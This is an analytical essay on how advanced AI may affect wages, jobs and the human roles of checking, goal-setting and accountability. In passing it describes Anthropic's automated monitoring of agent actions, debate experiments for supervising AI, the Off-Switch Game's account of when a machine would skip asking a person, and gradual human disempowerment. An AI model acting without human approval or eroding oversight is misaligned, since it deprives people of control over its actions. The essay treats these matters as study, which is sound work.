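In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines take over the simplest ones first. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, and enough of it is extremely complex, people always have something left to do and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Wages can also start to fall earlier if automation frees workers faster than investment provides equipment for them.

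The outcome depends on how much work consists of the most complex tasks, which nobody has measured. In some of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages can rise for years before they collapse, because workers become more productive at the tasks they still have. Rising wages are therefore weak evidence of a secure future.

### Checkers, builders and coordinators

Several models rest on the assumption that one kind of human work stays scarce, which prevents a general collapse in wages. In the example, a machine could check figures 20 times as fast as a person, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human time and experience limit how much automated work anyone can check, even as the cost of automation keeps falling. In their model, pay for any work whose results can be measured, however prestigious, falls towards the cost of computing, and more of the income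 goes to people who can check results and accept liability for them.

The conclusion Catalini and colleagues reach depends on machines remaining poor substitutes for human checkers. They argue that using one AI to check another creates false confidence, because both may have the same blind spots. This is a reasonable concern, but computers already do much of the checking of mathematical proofs. If they could reliably check a planning report too, the cost of machine time would again limit the human checker's pay. Catalini and colleagues also expect there to be fewer human experts, because companies will automate the junior work that trains them. That might raise the pay of the remaining experts, but it wouldn't help people who never got the chance to become experts.

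*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) starts from the fact that people currently build AI, and divides workers into three groups. Workers whom AI can replace, such as translators and routine programmers, compete with it directly, so their wages fall as it gets cheaper. Workers whom it helps but can't replace, such as doctors and teachers in the paper's account, see their wages rise in line with the economy. Workers needed to build it, such as machine-learning engineers, do even better because AI companies and other employers compete for them.

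During the transition, the ratio of the builders' wages to those of replaceable workers depends only on how productive AI is, not on the number of people in each group. If builders account for half the cost of producing AI, then by Jackson and Kanik's equations each doubling of its productivity quadruples the ratio. Training more engineers would not narrow the gap, although those who retrained would gain. Because total output grows, the government could tax the builders and compensate the workers AI replaces, leaving everyone better off than before.

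The builders do well in the model because it assumes that AI can't do their work. AI companies are trying to automate that work, and if they succeed, the builders would end up like the translators. The same is true of the doctors and teachers, whose place in the model is also assumed.

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, treats coordination as the scarce skill. Its main distinction is between being good at tasks and being good at working with others. In one example, a firm needs both coding and writing, and its weaker skill holds it back. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has an overall competence of only 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 on each skill, so their overall competence is 5. A team of people can therefore outperform an AI that is better overall than each of them individually.

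The example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators, who are poor at both tasks but help the others work together. Wages are in units of what it costs to run one copy of the AI, and people will work for as little as 0.25:

| AI available | Coders' and writers' wage | Coordinators' wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| About as good as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, but still weak at coordination | 0.39 | 0.48 |

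All 14 people keep their jobs when the average AI arrives, but their pay falls by 30 to 46 percent. With the strongest AI in the table, coordinators earn more than specialists, although both earn a small fraction of their former wages.

In another example, nobody will work for less than it costs to run a copy of the AI. As the AI gets better at tasks but no better at coordination, the specialists stop working and the coordinators move into teams of AI agents. The coordinators keep their jobs and earn more than that minimum, but their wages also fall along the plotted path. The two examples differ in several ways, but they illustrate how much employment depends on the lowest wage people will accept.

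Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. The coordinators' advantage disappears if AI learns to coordinate well. If the AI in their first example surpasses people at both tasks and coordination, the coders and writers keep their jobs in a smaller market, but the coordinators lose theirs, including anyone who retrained as a manager to stay ahead of AI.

AI agents are still poor at working together, according to research that Imas and colleagues cite. In one estimate, a team with ten times as many agents produced only three to five times as much. The estimate leaves out the value of finishing sooner, which is often the reason for using so many agents. It also covers only current agents, but someone considering a career as a coordinator needs to know how good agents will be in ten years.

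### What employment figures can show

AI has so far had little effect on total employment or pay. Imas and colleagues summarise studies that found chatbots barely changed overall earnings or hours. One found that only 3 to 7 percent of the time workers saved turned into higher pay. Much of this evidence predates companies' use of AI agents that can carry out long tasks.

People starting their careers have been affected more than the averages suggest. In occupations where AI can do much of the work, studies estimate that junior employment fell by 7.7 to 19 percent, mainly because companies hired fewer people. Starting wages in these jobs fell by 4.2 percent, while senior workers' jobs and pay held steady or improved. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below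 that of their peers. Work and earnings on freelance websites have also fallen since generative AI appeared, although the remaining jobs tend to be more complex.

These results fit the idea that AI first competes with people whose work is easiest to specify and check, and the warning that companies may stop training future experts. But they don't prove that AI caused the whole decline. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in that industry. Comparing young and older workers within the same company only partly solves this problem, because a company cutting costs for other reasons may stop hiring beginners first.

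Employment figures are even less useful for deciding between the optimists and the pessimists, because Restrepo's limit on wages applies fully only once machines can do all essential work, and the collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios may follow a long period of rising pay. The number of horses in the United States similarly grew about sixfold between 1840 and the First World War, partly because railways brought in more goods for them to haul from the station. In 1900, someone studying the demand for horses would have seen 60 years of growth alongside the steam engine.

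A more informative measure would be the cost of having AI do the work a person does in an hour, to the same standard, including the cost of correcting its mistakes. If that cost stays high because computing is scarce, Smith's argument gains support. If it falls far below the person's wage and employers still pay that wage, something other than the cost of computing is keeping the person in the job, such as a legal requirement or customers who want to deal with a human.

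## Which mental roles could stay with people

The companies that build AI use it more than almost any other employer, so they are a good place to see what people still do when machines can do much of the mental work. For now, their staff set the priorities, correct the AI agents and decide what to release. People might keep those roles because machines can't fill them or because laws and customers insist on a person, and one reason may outlast the other.

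### AI research

Anthropic tracks how it divides research between people and its Claude models. It uses a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where people play none. The results for August 2026 come from Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, and from Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*:

| Level | Who does what | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 to AL2 | AI does less than at AL3, or nothing | Under 10% |
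| AL3, "collaborates" | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction | At least 64% |
| AL4, "leads" | AI does most of a task from a general instruction, and a person supervises | 26% |
| AL5 | AI finds a problem, decides what to do, then builds, tests and deploys a solution, with nobody involved | None |

In February, Claude had led less than 1 percent of the work. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and had its own models rate the tasks, so generous ratings could explain some of the rise. The index also doesn't measure how much the human part matters, and someone who gives Claude the right instruction at the start may have made the project's most important decision.

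OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, but they still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

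OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Agents wrote more at every stage in August than in January, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of the total. Measuring the amount written understates planning, because a decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the project's code can take thousands of lines. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide what to release.

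In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on research questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. A second run on one of the questions, with an OpenAI model, had a similar result. Two cases are too few to establish how often agents fail, and developers have since released stronger models. But Anthropic has described a similar weakness, a lack of "research taste", by which it means the judgement to choose problems worth solving. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Claude could run a well-specified experiment at superhuman speed but was still much weaker at choosing goals.

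People also slow the agents down. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study in which agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person's instruction, decision or approval. For some of that time, the employee may simply have been in a meeting or asleep. But without the waiting, the same work would take a fifth of the time, which gives the company a strong reason to let agents go ahead without asking.

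### Software

Many programmers now spend less time writing code and more time supervising AI. Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its code in September 2026 (Rai, *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*). The average engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic had an obvious reason to impress investors, and these figures don't measure the quality of the code.

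Even so, somebody has to check the code. Suppose an engineer added 100 lines a day in 2024 and now adds 4,500. A colleague who reads 300 lines an hour would need 15 hours to review one day's work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In some teams, reading everything Claude produced in sessions with employees could take more than half the working week, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026). Anthropic responded by having Claude review every proposed change too.

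Supervising AI has become a larger part of the job. Business Today reports that setting up, directing and monitoring AI rose from 10 percent of employees' sessions with Claude in autumn 2025 to 22 percent in spring 2026. Managers also doubled the number of code changes they made themselves, so the roles of programmer and manager are less distinct than they were.

The engineers are not sure how long they will be needed as supervisors. An earlier study by Anthropic found that its programming agent typically took about 20 actions before it needed a person, up from 10 actions six months earlier. One engineer felt optimistic about the short term but thought AI would eventually "end up doing everything".

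### Mathematics

Mathematicians may soon have more results than they can read. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by the unreleased model that produced its Navier–Stokes proof. Many came with Lean proofs, which a computer can check, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. If a specialist needed two weeks to check one manuscript by reading, checking all 722 would take that specialist nearly 28 years.

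A computer can check the Lean proofs far faster than people can, but people still have to make sure that each one proves the intended theorem and decide which results other mathematicians would want to know. The human work has moved from finding proofs towards choosing and interpreting them, at least for the problems this model can solve.

### When checking is easier than doing

A person can sometimes check the work of a much more capable machine, because verifying an answer may take far less skill than finding it. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that

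193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287 = 147,573,952,589,676,412,927,

which is 2⁶⁷ − 1. He said that finding the two factors had taken him "three years of Sundays". Anyone with a pencil can check the multiplication in an afternoon, without being as good a mathematician as Cole or taking his word for anything.

A short program called a kernel checks every step of a formal proof. The proof can be millions of lines long, but a mathematician who can't follow it needs to trust only the kernel, which experts can inspect, and the statement of the theorem.

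Some answers are much harder to check than others. Suppose a machine produces a delivery route through 50 towns. A clerk can confirm that the route is under 1,000 kilometres long by adding up the distances. To confirm that no shorter route exists, the clerk would have to rule out about 3 × 10⁶² alternatives. Mathematicians have methods that avoid trying them all, but nobody knows a quick check that works for every such problem.

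Open-ended judgement is also difficult because people may disagree about what counts as a correct answer. A town planner can check the traffic figures in a machine's report, but she can't look up whether people will enjoy living in the new district in 20 years. She may also miss what the report leaves out. If it omits the best option, she would have to redo much of the planning herself to find it.

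Catalini and colleagues argue that human checking will stay scarce. They sort work by whether AI can do it cheaply and whether people can afford to check it. They note that the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. They worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check, such as long projects done by AI agents. Competition may push companies to use AI for this work anyway, and mistakes would then build up unnoticed.

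AI can make checking easier. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judge had not read. The models could quote passages, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Judges who followed a debate chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for judges who had no help. This is encouraging evidence that people can supervise a better-informed machine. But every question had a correct answer in a text that both models could quote, and no such text exists for questions about how a housing district will turn out.

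At Anthropic, machines already do most of the checking. Around 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and an automatic monitor examined every action before the agent took it. According to Mint, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. A slower system marked roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as suspicious and sent them for further automated review. People received about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000.

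Computers may also take over the checking of scientific results. CORE-Bench tests whether AI models can reproduce the findings of published papers from the original code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve 15 months later. Reproducing a calculation doesn't establish that the experiment was well designed, but it is work that a careful reviewer once had to do.

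People could probably supervise superhuman machines on some tasks that are easy for people to check. But this gives little reason to think their supervision will be needed, because machines can usually check those tasks easily too.

### Saying what people want

People can set an adviser's goals without being cleverer than the adviser. A patient may know nothing about surgery and still decide she would rather keep the use of her hand than avoid a long recovery. Similarly, a health ministry could tell a superhuman machine to prioritize reducing infant deaths, even if none of its officials could follow the machine's analysis.

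Machines already set some smaller goals. Adam, a robot scientist built by King and his colleagues, formed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose experiments that would distinguish between them and ran those experiments, but people had decided that it would study yeast. As machines improve, people could specify less of the work while still choosing its overall purpose.

They would have less reason to do even that if a machine could learn what they wanted. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then had a language model use the transcripts to answer a social survey as each person would. The model predicted people's answers 85 percent as accurately as people repeated their own answers two weeks later. In 2006 David Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed studies of people chosen to make medical decisions for someone else, usually a relative, and found that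 they predicted the patient's wishes correctly only 68 percent of the time. The two figures measure different things, but a machine wouldn't have to predict someone's wishes perfectly to do as well as the people who now decide for them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a mathematical account of when a machine should leave a decision to a person. Suppose the machine has a plan that is worth +10 to her if she would approve of the result and −10 if she wouldn't. It can go ahead, or it can ask her first and drop the plan if she objects. If the machine is 60 percent sure that the plan is good, going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If she always knows what is good for her, asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because she stops every bad plan.

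| How sure the machine is | Goes ahead | Asks someone who is always right | Asks someone who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

A machine that is unsure what a person wants has a good reason to ask her, even if it is far more intelligent than she is. As it learns what she wants, the benefit of asking shrinks, and any delay could outweigh it. If she is wrong about her own interests 5 percent of the time, the machine serves her better by not asking once it is more than 95 percent sure. The model also assumes that the machine cares only about her interests and is right about how sure it is. If either assumption fails, her power to say no is worth much more than the table suggests.

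Being able to predict a choice also does not by itself give a computer the right to make it. Even if a pollster could forecast an election almost perfectly, few voters would agree to cancel it. When a ministry weighs infant deaths against missed school days, the public may have no settled preference for a computer to learn, because people work out what they think by arguing about it. They also disagree, so somebody has to decide whose wishes count and how much.

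This is the best reason to expect people to keep some role in setting goals, since it depends on their authority rather than their ability. But it wouldn't keep many people busy. A town's residents could vote in an afternoon on what they want from a new district and leave machines to plan it. They might also ask a machine for advice before voting.

### Answering for the result

Some laws require human oversight of a machine however well it performs. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act obliges developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output and stop it. When a system identifies someone at a distance, for example by their face, two qualified people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts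 on it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people the right not to have a computer alone make decisions that seriously affect them. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely heavily on the score. Otherwise, a bank could have avoided the rule by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. In 2026 California adopted a similar principle for employment by banning employers from firing anyone based solely on an AI system's decision.

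Clients may also want someone to hold responsible. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) argues that lawyers, doctors and licensed engineers can charge more because they bear the risk of being wrong. Even if AI gave equally good advice, it could not fully replace them until someone else could take on the legal and moral liability.

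A company could be held legally responsible for work that a computer does. Waymo's taxis carry paying passengers without a driver, so an injured passenger would bring a claim against a business instead of a driver. A developer or insurer could similarly accept liability for tax advice, and the tax lawyer would then lose the work. Legislators could also remove legal protection for human decisions, and they may do so if those decisions turn out worse than the computer's.

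A legal duty to supervise a machine doesn't make someone able to do it. In a 2022 paper, Ben Green examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies can make a faulty system look safe. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators in 1983.

The person may then take the blame for something they could barely control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this role a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had a duty to watch, but people do this kind of watching badly, and her employer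 had designed the job.

### Work that people want from other people

Some customers want a human even when the law doesn't require one. A patient may want her therapist to be someone who has chosen to listen to her. Chess fans still follow human champions, although a free program could beat any of them.

McGurk and Khachaturov cite several experiments on people's preference for human-made work. People valued a product more when it was labelled handmade. They also rated identical pictures more highly when they thought a person had made them. In auctions where bidders had a reason to state their true price, they offered less for art they believed AI had helped make, and even slight AI involvement had a large effect.

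This preference concerns where the work came from, which people often can't detect. In 2024 Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked people without special knowledge of poetry to tell poems by famous poets from AI imitations. They were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, readers rated the AI poems higher overall, but they rated any poem lower if they thought AI had written it. A poet who wants to charge for being human may therefore have to prove it, which is why McGurk and Khachaturov want governments to support systems that certify human work.

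They concede that nobody has shown that the preference for human work could support large numbers of workers. Factories drove down the earnings of many skilled artisans even though some buyers still liked handmade goods. The experiments also mostly concern art and craft, where the maker is part of the appeal. The preference may protect therapists and novelists, but it gives town planners little help, because someone who needs to know whether a drain will flood probably cares much less about who did the calculation.

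### If nobody needed the help

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do if machines could meet all their practical needs. In what he calls shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs but still have useful things to do, such as exercising to stay healthy or studying to understand something. In deep redundancy, technology could give them the same health or understanding without the effort.

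Some purposes would remain for people because the effort is part of the goal. A golfer's goal, for example, is to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so carrying it there wouldn't count. People could likewise take up difficult mental projects with rules against asking a machine for the answer. Bostrom also discusses purposes that people can give one another. If a man wants his daughter to write the speech for his birthday, a computer can't satisfy that wish by writing a better one. A community that wants to continue its own traditions has a similar reason to do the work itself.

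Computers could still assist this kind of thinking by inventing problems, playing at a suitable level or teaching, as they do for Go players. This would reverse Licklider's plan, in which computers would take over the clerical work so that people could reach results sooner. Here the results would be available immediately, and people would do the thinking for its own sake. Many would enjoy that, but it would be less of a comfort to a doctor or planner whose satisfaction came from other people needing her work.

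### Roles that exist only in name

People could keep every role described so far and still lose their influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies and governments have served human interests partly because they could not work without people. Companies need employees and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate.

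Suppose AI takes over most of the work and a government comes to collect most of its revenue from companies that run AI. It then has less reason to keep its citizens educated, prosperous or content. They can still vote, but machines write the policies, supply the news and advise the ministers. Companies that have grown rich from AI can spend some of that money on shaping laws and opinion, which weakens the voters further. This can happen without anyone planning it or any machine seizing power, because each step saves somebody time or money.

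The argument assumes that people who stop being useful eventually lose influence. Retired people are a partial counterexample, since few of them work, yet governments in many democracies take great care not to cut their pensions. Kulveit and his colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire, in states that still depend on those workers. No society has yet reached the point where it needs hardly anyone's work, but countries that live on oil revenue give some reason to worry.

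A human decision can become a formality. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months after a computer program flagged them. Officially, a doctor made each decision, but the doctors reportedly spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account. The program was far simpler than today's AI.

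People who rely on AI could also lose the skills they need to supervise it. In 2025 METR began an experiment that required programmers to do some tasks without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number declined to take part because they didn't want to work without it. This is evidence that they strongly prefer to work with AI, not that they have lost the ability to work without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have contributed to the refusals.

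The evidence that people lose skills by relying on machines is mixed. Margondai and colleagues consider aviation the best-established case. Pilots who rely on automation keep most of their manual skill, but they get worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next, the abilities a supervisor most needs. The studies of generative AI are weaker. In one, 83 percent of those who wrote an essay with a language model could not accurately quote their own essay straight afterwards. The study had only 54 participants across three groups, and other researchers have criticised its analysis. A survey of 319 office workers found that the more confidence they had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported doing, but it doesn't establish which caused the other.

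Some evidence also suggests that people can hand over mental work without harm. Two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, found that using calculators improved pupils' mathematical skills. An analysis of more than 400,000 older adults found less cognitive impairment among those who used digital technology, although people may stop using it as their cognition declines. Even in the study of endoscopists who found fewer growths after their clinics introduced AI, other measures, such as the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues hypothesize that generative AI may differ from calculators because it can take over composing an argument as well as doing arithmetic.

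A profession can lose its skills even if its current members keep theirs, because it may stop training new people. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the share of beginners among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 percent to 9 percent. The company was growing and changing in other ways, so AI may not be the only cause. Catalini and colleagues argue that experienced workers can also speed up their own replacement, since companies use their corrections and notes to train the next AI system.

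An organisation can test whether the people who check its decisions are still checking them carefully. Airports do this by occasionally adding a false image of a weapon to the X-ray picture of a bag, to see whether the screener notices. A ministry could add a few deliberately bad recommendations to the ones its officials review, and withdraw them before they did any harm. If the officials approved most of the bad ones, the ministry would need to give them more time or better training, or stop claiming that a person made the decision.
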